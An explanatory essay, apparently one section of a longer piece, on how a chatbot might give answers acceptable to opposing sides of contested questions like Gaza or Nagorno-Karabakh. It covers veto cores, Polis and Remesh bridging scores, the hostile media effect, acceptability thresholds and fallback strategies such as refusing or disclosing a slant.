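| 1 | 1st | 10th | Opponents |
| 2 | 2nd | 9th | Opponents |
| 3 | 3rd | 8th | Nobody |
| 4 | 4th | 7th | Nobody |
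| 5 to 10 | 5th to 10th | 6th to 1st | Supporters |

The three opponents need more than seven statements that they prefer, so at least eight, and can block only their bottom two. The seven supporters need more than three, so at least four, and can block their bottom six. However the two camps rank the statements, their separate vetoes cover at most eight of the ten, so at least two survive. (All ten people together can also block any statement that everyone ranks below some other one. If both camps preferred one survivor to the other, only the better one would be in the core.)

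Under the Schulze method, statement 1 would beat every rival by seven votes to three, although it is the opponents' last choice. The core excludes statement 1, but the opponents still get only their seventh or eighth choice.

Maximum equal approval would probably favour statement 5 or 6, which both camps rank near the middle, but the supporters can block both. The two ideas conflict here because only the core gives each camp influence in proportion to its size. If each camp had five people, each could block its bottom four statements, leaving only 5 and 6. A developer who wanted the core's protection for a neutral answer rather than a group decision could therefore give each side half the votes.

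### Why some statement always survives

Suppose ten people are given 11 statements, and each person in turn strikes out the remaining statement they like least, leaving one at the end. Three of the people could block that statement only if there were eight others that they all preferred to it, since 70% of 11 is 7.7. Each of the three struck out a statement they liked less than the survivor, so those three statements and the survivor itself can't be among the eight. That leaves at most seven candidates. The same count shows that a coalition of any other size can't block the survivor either, and a version of this procedure works for any finite numbers of people and statements.

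The argument doesn't depend on how much anyone likes the surviving statement. If all 11 statements insulted the opponents of vouchers, one of them would still be in the core. The guarantee is relative to the alternatives, so it doesn't ensure that a statement meets an absolute standard of acceptability.

Small changes to the definition can remove even this guarantee. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, consider a stronger veto, under which a coalition can block an option if each member prefers enough alternatives to it, even if those alternatives differ between members. If one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, the first vetoes c and the second vetoes a. Together they also veto b, because each prefers a different option to it, so no option is left.

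The ordinary core can also be empty if there are endless possible statements, as there nearly are with a language model, because there might always be another one that everyone likes better. Chooi and colleagues therefore add some slack, ε, to the right-hand side of the condition. With ε = 0.01, a coalition of 30% can block a statement only if it prefers more than 71% of the alternatives, instead of 70%. The researchers show that for any positive ε, at least a share ε of the model's output is in the core.

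This gives a rough estimate for 16 drafts. If they are independent, the chance that none is in the core is at most (1 − ε)^16, which is about 5% when ε is 0.17. So there is at least about a 95% chance that the drafts include one that a coalition of 30% could block only by agreeing on more than 87% of everything the model might have written. This guarantee is weak, and the machine would still have to identify that draft. However, the calculation assumes the worst case, and typical results may be much better.

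The idea also applies to choosing several options at once. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) points out that vetoes suit choices among bad options, such as deciding which programmes to cut, where giving each group an option it likes makes little sense.

### Who writes the alternatives

Since a coalition's power depends on the share of statements it prefers, whoever writes the statements can change the result. In the voucher example, the model could add ten near-copies of statement 1, the opponents' least favourite, to the original ten statements. The opponents could then block their bottom five of the 20, and the supporters their bottom 13. If the camps still ranked everything in opposite orders, the two statements left would both be versions of statement 1. The opponents would lose all the protection they had, even though nobody had changed their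 mind about vouchers.

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the statements. They suggest using either a model trained specially for the task or one not yet trained to behave as an assistant, since models of the second kind seem to be more politically moderate. Another option is to pick voters at random and have the model write from their perspectives, but this counts the size of each camp twice. Seven of the ten statements would then typically favour vouchers, and the survivors would be the supporters' third and fourth choices among those seven. If five statements came from each camp, the survivors would be the supporters' third and fourth choices out of five, which are closer to the opponents' position.

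Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on simulated people. For each topic, GPT-5 mini played 100 characters, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each character's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 of the characters and 20 of the statements. The table gives the average slack that the winning statement needed to be in the core for all 100 characters, so lower is better.

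| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| A veto rule that picks from the core of the 20 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| A statement at random | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Schulze did about ten times worse than the veto rule, but 0.0108 is only about one percentage point of slack. In varied groups like these, its winner is usually in the core or very close to it. The criticism matters more for groups split into two solid blocs, as in the voucher example. A low average can also include a few groups whose minority did badly, and real people might rank the statements differently from the characters.

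The researchers also had GPT write a common-ground statement. Given only the topic of abortion, it did reasonably well for a mixed population, with a slack of 0.0103. When all the voters were conservative characters, the slack rose to 0.2775, worse than picking one of their statements at random (0.1751). Giving GPT descriptions of the 20 sampled voters lowered the slack to 0.1065, still far above the veto rule's 0.0013. Without information about its audience, a model evidently writes statements suited to some average public, and a group that differs from that public may not recognise the result as common ground.

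### The scores used by Polis and Remesh

Participants can also write the statements themselves. On the online platforms Polis and Remesh, people submit comments and vote on one another's, and the platform searches for comments supported across the groups. Polis has informed ridesharing policy in Taiwan, and the United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya.

*The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, compares the two platforms' scores. Polis sorts participants into groups by their votes, then multiplies the groups' approval rates together, which resembles the Nash rule in bargaining theory. Remesh usually starts from groups that the organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and takes the lowest approval rate, which follows the egalitarian rule.

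Suppose a group of 70 people and a group of 30 vote on two comments, and 60 of the 100 approve of each comment.

| Approvers in each group | Rate in the group of 70 | Rate in the group of 30 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 18 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.43 (3/7) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The comment with equal approval rates scores higher on the minimum, and the one with equal numbers of approvers scores higher on the product. An extra approver raises the small group's rate by 1/30, while losing one lowers the large group's rate by only 1/70, so the product rises as approval shifts towards the small group, until each group has 30 approvers. At that split, 40 of the 70 people in the large group don't approve. The minimum is the better choice here if neutrality means equal approval rates.

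### One division or many

Blair and colleagues' main objection applies to both platforms, because each divides participants in a single, fixed way. A comment can appeal to both sides of that division and still split people along another, like the Community Notes that appeal to people in both parties, but only to those who trust health agencies.

Polis can also divide people into groups poorly. Blair and colleagues applied its method to a survey in which 2,836 French voters could approve of any number of candidates in the 2007 presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist, received approval from 47% of them, and his supporters came from across the political spectrum. Polis's score ranked him 11th of 12 because of how the clustering program had grouped the voters.

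In their alternative, each comment divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't. They score a comment by averaging how well it bridges each of these divisions.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether the state should offer vouchers and on whether teachers' unions are too powerful, and they split 50–50 on each question. Sixty of them approve of comment X, and 52 approve of comment Z.

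| Comment | Approval on each side of the voucher split | Approval on each side of the union split | Average of the two minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.52 |

X wins on the voucher split alone. Averaging across splits changes the winner to Z, because X has little support among people who don't object to the unions.

Pairwise disagreement is an alternative to the minimum. For every pair of people who approve of a comment, it adds the share of all comments on which the two vote differently. A comment scores high if many people approve of it and they agree about little else. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (Neoh, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) also avoids fixed groups when choosing public projects to fund. It counts the pairs of voters who approve of the same funded project. That measure is useful for a set of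 projects, but for a single statement it depends only on the statement's popularity.

Averaging also copes better with missing votes, which matters because most participants vote on only a few comments. A typical Polis dataset contains about 15% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid votes from the French data, the averaged scores kept the candidates in much the same order, but Polis's ranking became unreliable once more than half the votes were missing. With few votes, and with comments shown in the way Polis selects them, its ranking tended to run opposite to the one from the full data. The likely reason is that Polis's ranking depends on its clustering, which is unreliable when there are few votes.

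The scores can still rank different comments highest. In a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the top comment by the averaged minimum said that businesses shouldn't pay less than a livable wage. The top one by Polis's product expressed worry about higher prices, and the top one by pairwise disagreement called the measure a good but imperfect start. Between 59% and 72% of voters approved of each. Each comment leans toward one side on the wage, so a comment that bridges the participants needn't be a neutral answer to the question under discussion.

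Averaging over comments also gives more weight to subjects that attract more comments, much as a voting advice tool gives more weight to subjects with more statements. Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more comments. They suggest giving less weight to platitudes and irrelevant remarks, but someone would have to decide which remarks are irrelevant.

Averages can also hide the division that matters most. A comment that scores 0.9 on nine divisions and 0.1 on the tenth averages 0.82, which is higher than a comment that scores 0.8 on all ten. If the question is about vouchers and the tenth division is the voucher split, choosing the first comment would be a mistake. When a chatbot answers a particular contested question, the natural groups to compare are the sides on that question, as in the PARETO survey. Averaging is better suited to an open discussion, where nobody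 knows in advance what will divide the participants.

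## When no answer is acceptable to every side

A scoring rule always produces a winner, even if most people on every side dislike it. Maximum equal approval does too, and the veto core guarantees only that some statement remains. To decide whether the winner is good enough, a developer needs an acceptability threshold, the lowest approval score at which an output counts as acceptable to a side.

Each side then has a set of acceptable outputs, and a shared answer exists only if all these sets overlap. To check, find the output whose lowest score from any side is highest. With two sides and a threshold of t, the condition is

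max min(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)) ≥ t, over all replies y

The output with the highest lowest score is acceptable to every side if that score is at least t. Otherwise, no output is acceptable to every side, because every other output's lowest score is also below t.

### Twenty percent on each side

Stray guessed that even the best answer to the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. The table shows the three chatbot answers Stray collected, with invented percentages that match this guess.

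| Answer | Approval among people who say it is a genocide | Approval among people who say it is not | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, leans no | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 2, leans yes | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 3, arguments for both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With a threshold of 50%, the first group accepts only answer 2 and the second accepts only answer 1, so no answer is acceptable to both. Answer 3 is still the point of maximum equal approval, but only 20% of each group approve of it. A coin toss between answers 1 and 2 would raise average approval to 32.5% in each group. In the PARETO survey, by contrast, the balanced response did better than a coin toss.

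If the developer lowers the threshold to 20%, answer 3 becomes acceptable without anyone liking it more, so the developer has to justify the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60 for the average rating, every PARETO issue had a shared reply, but probably none had one at 0.75, the value of "agree". Stray and colleagues want neutrality to keep everyone's trust, which suggests setting the threshold at the score below which people stop using a source. Their survey couldn't measure that score because it asked people only what they intended to do.

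Low scores can also result from poor drafts. Answer 3 ended by claiming that genocide is not "a standard or universally accepted term in international law", although the Genocide Convention has defined it since 1948. A better model would leave that out, and a few more people on each side might then approve. Failing with a handful of drafts therefore doesn't prove that no shared answer exists. Still, some obstacles would remain however many drafts the developer tried.

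### Objecting to the other side's presence

Some readers reject an answer because it includes their opponents' views. Stray and colleagues explained the steep falls in approval on abortion and police funding this way. Participants who disliked a balanced response were more likely to complain of false "both-sides-ism" than those who disliked a default one. Some people who disliked a response objected that it applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem, which they found dehumanising.

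An answer that lists arguments for and against the claim that a genocide took place in Gaza is likely to draw complaints from both sides. Someone who believes the claim may see the arguments against it as a platform for denial, while someone who considers it a slander may think the arguments for it spread the slander. Better arguments won't satisfy either of them, and deleting one list would please one side but make the answer less acceptable to the other.

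Stray borrows a distinction from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants citizens to treat opponents as "adversaries" to compete with, not "enemies" to destroy. People who see their opponents as adversaries can tolerate a text that quotes them. A developer can do little about people who see their opponents as enemies, but such people prevent a shared answer only if there are enough of them to pull their side's score below the threshold.

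### One border, one name

Some outputs have room for only one view. Nagorno-Karabakh is a region that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan. Ethnic Armenians, who call it Artsakh, governed it for about three decades, until Azerbaijan took full control in September 2023 and almost all of them fled. Suppose a user asks a voice assistant that can only give one-word replies which country the region belongs to. "Azerbaijan" might win approval from 90% of one side and 5% of the other, and "Armenia" the reverse. Either answer's lowest approval from any side is then 5%, and no compromise answer is available. The same problem arises with a map that has room for one name, or a yes-or-no answer about Gaza.

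Researchers sometimes make a model choose between claimants on purpose. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) tested language models with multiple-choice questions about which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, asked in English and in each claimant's language. Forcing a choice makes it easy to see whether a model contradicts itself across languages, but it rules out the answer that one country controls the territory and another claims it.

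Developers can often give each side part of what it wants by allowing more space for the output. A chatbot can say that Nagorno-Karabakh is legally part of Azerbaijan, that Armenians lived there for centuries, and that nearly all of them fled in 2023. A map can print both sides' names for a place and use a dashed line for the border. People may still argue about which name comes first, but having their name listed second is a smaller loss than having it left out.

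### The hostile media effect

The hostile media effect can make an even-handed answer look slanted to both sides. In the classic experiment, described in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps. Lebanese militiamen had killed civilians there after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, and the segments dealt largely with whether Israel was responsible.

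| | Pro-Israeli students (68) | Neutral students (49) | Pro-Arab students (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, from 1 (against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel they thought favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they thought unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers they expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The news may have leaned one way, and the researchers had no objective measure of whether it did. But it can't have leaned against both sides at once, so at least one group was wrong about the direction.

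Vallone and colleagues found two mechanisms behind perceived bias. First, a person who thinks the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side will consider an even-handed report unfair, even if she reads it accurately. Making the report more balanced won't satisfy her, because she objects to the balance itself. Second, the two groups perceived or remembered different content, as their estimates of the favourable references show. The gap in perceived bias remained after the researchers allowed for these differences, so both mechanisms seem to have contributed.

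Even a sympathetic reader can misjudge which way a text leans. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* describes Stray's three answers as one that takes a firm stance, one that takes no position and one that gives both sides, but the second answer leans towards calling the war a genocide.

The effect depends on how much people care. In a telephone survey just before the 1980 US presidential election, 66% of 160 voters told Vallone and colleagues that the media had been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, when few people still had strong feelings about it, the team found no general tendency to see hostile bias in articles about the candidates. In *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News*, Du, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a later meta-analysis of 34 studies that found a moderate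 effect, stronger among people more involved in the issue.

Both words and pictures can produce the effect. *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports two experiments in which supporters of Israel and supporters of Palestine each saw a balanced series of photographs as biased towards the other side.

Outside the laboratory, the effect can be much smaller. Wölfle and Schmuck (2025), in *Hostile Legacy Media, Friendly Social Media?*, surveyed 569 young Austrians in December 2023 about news of the war in Gaza. Supporters of each side saw newspapers and broadcasters as biased towards the other. The strongest supporters of Israel and of Palestine differed by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale, or 9% of its range, whereas Vallone's two groups differed by nearly half the range. However, the Austrians were rating the news in general, and each had seen different coverage. They also saw posts by ordinary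 social media users as biased to a similar degree, but towards their own side.

It is unclear whether people will judge a chatbot more like a newspaper or a friend. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted them less.

A simple model shows when the effect rules out a shared answer. Suppose that texts about Gaza lie on a line from −10 (arguing that there was no genocide) to +10 (arguing that there was), and that each side accepts any text it perceives as leaning no more than 3 points against it. If both sides perceive texts accurately, both accept everything from −3 to +3. If both perceive every text as 4 points more hostile than it is, the side that believes there was a genocide accepts only texts at +1 or above, and the other side accepts only texts at −1 or below. No text is acceptable to both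 once the misperception is larger than the tolerance. On most of the PARETO issues, the misperception was evidently not that large, since the balanced response did well with both sides.

### Disputes about the dispute

So far the sides have been fixed, but people can also reject an answer because it divides the dispute into the wrong sides. Someone who thinks that Israel committed war crimes but not genocide won't find that position in a list of arguments for and against the charge of genocide. A developer who surveys Americans about Gaza will find different sides from one who surveys Israelis and Palestinians.

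Nationality can be misleading too. Armenia's government has recognised Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan since 2023, though many Armenians reject this. The roughly 100,000 people who fled the region have more at stake than anyone, but they are too few to change a national average much.

One side may also deny that the dispute involves a question of value. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 that Nagorno-Karabakh is part of Azerbaijan, which is correct under international law. *Artsakh Between History and Sovereignty* (2026), an article in an Armenian journal, examines that statement in light of the region's history, culture and language. People who think the law settles the matter will see this history as a distraction, while those who give history more weight will find the legal answer evasive. Wikipedia's editors had a similar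 argument about whether governments' denials made the genocide in Gaza a contested claim.

Breaking the question into parts can help. An answer about whether genocide has occurred in Gaza could report how many people died and what officials said, explain that genocide legally requires an intent to destroy a group, and name the bodies that have reached a conclusion. Both sides might accept most of these parts but still reject the whole answer because it doesn't give the verdict they think is right.

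### Withholding approval as a tactic

Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans sometimes complain of bias just to get more favourable coverage. A threshold rewards this if the developer redrafts after every failure. Suppose 55% of each side would honestly approve of answer 3, enough to pass a threshold of 50%. A campaign group persuades some people on the "no" side to withhold their approval, and approval on that side falls to 40%. If the developer then shifts the text towards "no", the tactic has worked, and the other side has a reason to copy it. If both sides do this, the developer will wrongly conclude that no answer is acceptable to both.

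By committing to a fallback in advance, the developer could discourage people from pretending to dislike an answer. If the fallback is a refusal, and people on both sides prefer answer 3 to a refusal, anyone who pretends to dislike answer 3 risks getting the refusal instead. This doesn't deter a side that prefers the refusal.

Tactical answers probably matter less in a survey of randomly chosen strangers than in an open vote. The students in the 1985 experiment also seem to have been sincere, because each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side, when partisans would surely rather believe the opposite.

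### Three groups that agree only in pairs

With three groups, each pair can have an answer that both accept even when no answer is acceptable to all three. Suppose an answer about Gaza consists of sentences supporting the charge of genocide and sentences opposing it. The first group accepts any answer with at least six supporting sentences, the second accepts any with at least six opposing sentences, and the third accepts any with at most ten sentences overall.

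| Groups | Sentences for | Sentences against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First and third | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Second and third | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All three | at least 6 | at least 6 | at most 10, which is impossible |

If every two groups have an acceptable answer in common, then all the groups do, provided that answers differ in only one respect and each group accepts an unbroken interval. Suppose three groups accept the intervals from −8 to 1, from −2 to 4 and from 0 to 9 on a line from −10 to +10. Every two of these intervals overlap, so none starts after another ends. The last to start (at 0) therefore starts no later than the first to end (at 1), and all three groups accept everything from 0 to 1. The same argument works for any finite number of groups.

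Helly's theorem extends this to more dimensions. It requires the answers each group accepts to form a convex set, meaning that a group that accepts two answers also accepts every answer on the straight line between them. If answers vary in d respects and there are more than d groups, some answer is acceptable to all of them provided that every d + 1 groups have an acceptable answer in common. On a line, d is 1, so checking pairs is enough. In the example with sentences for and against, d is 2, so the developer has to check all three groups together.

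Real texts vary in many more respects, such as tone, order, length and choice of sources. With four such respects, a developer would have to check every combination of five groups, and five may be as many groups as a survey can handle. In practice, the theorem therefore saves no work, and the developer has to test the same text on every group.

The result for a single line also fails if a group's acceptable answers have a gap in the middle. Some PARETO participants wanted a straight answer. A group that accepts a clear yes or a clear no, but nothing in between, could agree with one side on yes and with the other on no. Those two sides could agree with each other on an answer in between, but no single answer would be acceptable to all three groups.

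Knowing which requirement causes the conflict can suggest a fix. In the example with three groups, the chatbot could show a two-sentence summary and put six sentences for each view behind a link. The third group would get its short answer, and the other two would get their arguments, provided they don't mind clicking.

### Gaus's eligible set

Political philosophers face a similar problem with laws. *Public Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the principle that a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Some philosophers require everyone to have the same reasons, while others, including Gerald Gaus, let the reasons differ, just as two people can be pleased to trade apples for bananas for different reasons.

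Gaus applied this idea to moral rules as well. According to Taylor's *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes*, Gaus held that a rule has authority only if each "normal moral agent" has sufficient reasons to internalise it. He used the term "eligible set" for the rules that everyone has reason to prefer to having no rule on the matter. This set is the overlap of everyone's sets of acceptable rules, with having no rule as the threshold for acceptability.

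Critics object that the eligible set may be empty, because a diverse public could include someone with a good reason to reject any given rule. The usual reply is that having no rule is often terrible, so people who disagree about the best property law may all prefer any of several laws to none. Lister (2011) adds that reasonable people will disagree about which laws are in the eligible set, and concludes that public justification can be an ideal to aim for but not a threshold that laws must pass to have authority. A developer who announces that an answer about Gaza is "acceptable to all sides" can likewise expect people to dispute whether it is.

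The comparison between laws and chatbots has limits. Philosophers demand so much of laws because laws are coercive, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ignore it. Philosophers also usually consider what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned well, while a survey records what they accept now. Counting only well-informed approval could reduce the overlap in what opposing sides accept, because in the 1985 experiment, the partisans who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side.

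### Refusal as the baseline

Declining to answer is a chatbot's equivalent of having no rule. Suppose a refusal to discuss Gaza gets approval from 10% of people who say it is a genocide and 15% of people who say it is not. Answer 3 does better, with 20% approval from each group, so it is acceptable by this standard even though it falls far short of 50%.

Now suppose that 30% of people who say it is not a genocide approve of a chatbot refusing to answer. Answer 3 is no longer acceptable to them, though their opinion of it hasn't changed. Answer 1 is still unacceptable to the other side, and answer 2 to this one, so no answer beats refusal with both. The side that minds refusal less can block every answer, just as supporters of a misleading post on X can block every note when the default is no note.

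Percentages are only a rough substitute for Gaus's comparison, because he requires every person to prefer the rule to having none. Approval could rise from 10% to 20% even if everyone who approved of the refusal hated answer 3. A survey could avoid this by asking each person whether they prefer answer 3 or a refusal. It should also explain what is likely to happen after a refusal. Most users will ask another chatbot or run a search, so the realistic alternative to answer 3 is whatever they find there.

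### Five fallbacks

If no answer passes, the developer can still give answer 3, as Stray recommends by default, and accept that most people will dislike it. Here are five alternatives.

| Fallback | Reply to the question about Gaza | Main cost | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | Users look elsewhere, and silence may suit one side | Stray and colleagues call it potentially valid |
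| Disclose a stance | A verdict with a label stating its slant | Opponents may distrust even the accurate parts | Fisher and colleagues, as an approximation of neutrality |
| Vary the answer by group | Answer 1 for some users, answer 2 for others | People no longer share an account of events | Map companies, for borders |
| Follow a fair procedure | Whatever a published rule gives | The losers dispute the rule | Gaus, for laws |
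| Openly take a side | Answer 1 or answer 2 for everyone | The other side leaves | Makers of partisan chatbots |

A refusal is neutral only if it is consistent, and companies have found consistency hard to achieve. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which Microsoft's Copilot blocked 93% of prompts about EU elections in English but only 23% in Greek. For US elections, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. If a chatbot refused to discuss Gaza this unevenly, it would turn away most English speakers while giving its judgment to speakers of another language. Its developer would also have to explain why it discusses whether other wars were genocides but not the war in Gaza.

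Disclosing a system's slant lets users correct for it, but they may correct too much. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who saw a short message saying it was biased against their party. Because ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, people who discounted what it said were left less well informed.

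News outlets with a known leaning have the same difficulty. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two experiments, with more than 1,600 people in total, in which partisans perceived neutral coverage as biased when it came from an outlet on the other side. The perceived bias had little effect on their willingness to share the news, so a labelled chatbot might lose less influence than its ratings suggest.

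Giving each group its own answer is common for borders. Google Maps shows different borders depending on the user's country, which at least lets the company comply with local laws, and anyone who knows this can look up the other version. Separate answers are much harder to defend on questions of fact. The University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* reports that ChatGPT gave higher figures for civilian deaths in the Middle East when asked in Arabic than in Hebrew. According to Language Magazine, GPT-3.5's estimates of deaths in particular airstrikes were on average 34% lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the group under attack. If an Arabic speaker read that 100 people had died and a Hebrew speaker read 66, at least one of them would have the wrong number, even if both approved of the figure they got.

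Nobody designed GPT-3.5 to do this, and the model is long out of date, but the risk remains wherever training data differs by language. Researchers have continued to test for it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tested models with questions about the disputed Aegean islands in both Turkish and Greek.

Under a fair procedure, people seek agreement on the rule that produces an answer rather than on the answer itself. For example, people who could never agree on an answer about Gaza might agree that a chatbot should call something a genocide only after an international court has done so. Philosophers make a similar choice when they decide what has to be publicly justified. Rawls required public justification for constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, while Gaus required it for individual laws.

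Few people would accept the consequences of that rule, even though it sounds impartial. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Nazi leaders of crimes against humanity and not of genocide, which wasn't yet a separate crime in international law. Under a strict version of the rule, the chatbot would therefore have to hedge about whether the Holocaust was genocide. It would also have to hedge about the killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire, which no international court has judged. If the developer adds exceptions, people will disagree about those instead. Gaus argued that a society needs a justified procedure for settling such disputes, but people can then disagree about the procedure.

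A more modest procedural rule would require the chatbot to apply the same standard whoever is accused. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests this by swapping the countries in invented scenarios. In one scenario, UN monitors report in 2028 that Armenian forces have recruited about 3,500 children from Azerbaijani communities. A second version reverses the roles. Mistral-Small-3.2's two legal assessments began almost identically but later treated the countries differently. Both sides have reason to want a chatbot to pass this test, even if they disagree on the verdict. But a chatbot could pass by calling every war a genocide or by calling none a genocide, so the test gives no basis for choosing between answers 1 and 2.

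The last option is to take a side openly. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them overtly political, and reports that new models on conservative social media sites are dividing the market. Stray has no objection to selling an AI that takes a stand, and points out that every major AI company already builds in some moral commitments. A developer who finds the evidence of genocide overwhelming could reasonably value a truthful answer over one both sides accept, as most people would on the safety of the measles vaccine.

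A company that takes a side loses the other side's trust, at least on that subject. Stray's main objection is that a popular chatbot gets thousands or millions of controversial questions that its designers never foresaw, in countries they know little about. A company might study Gaza closely enough to defend a verdict, but it can't do the same for every border dispute, so it still needs a default for the rest.
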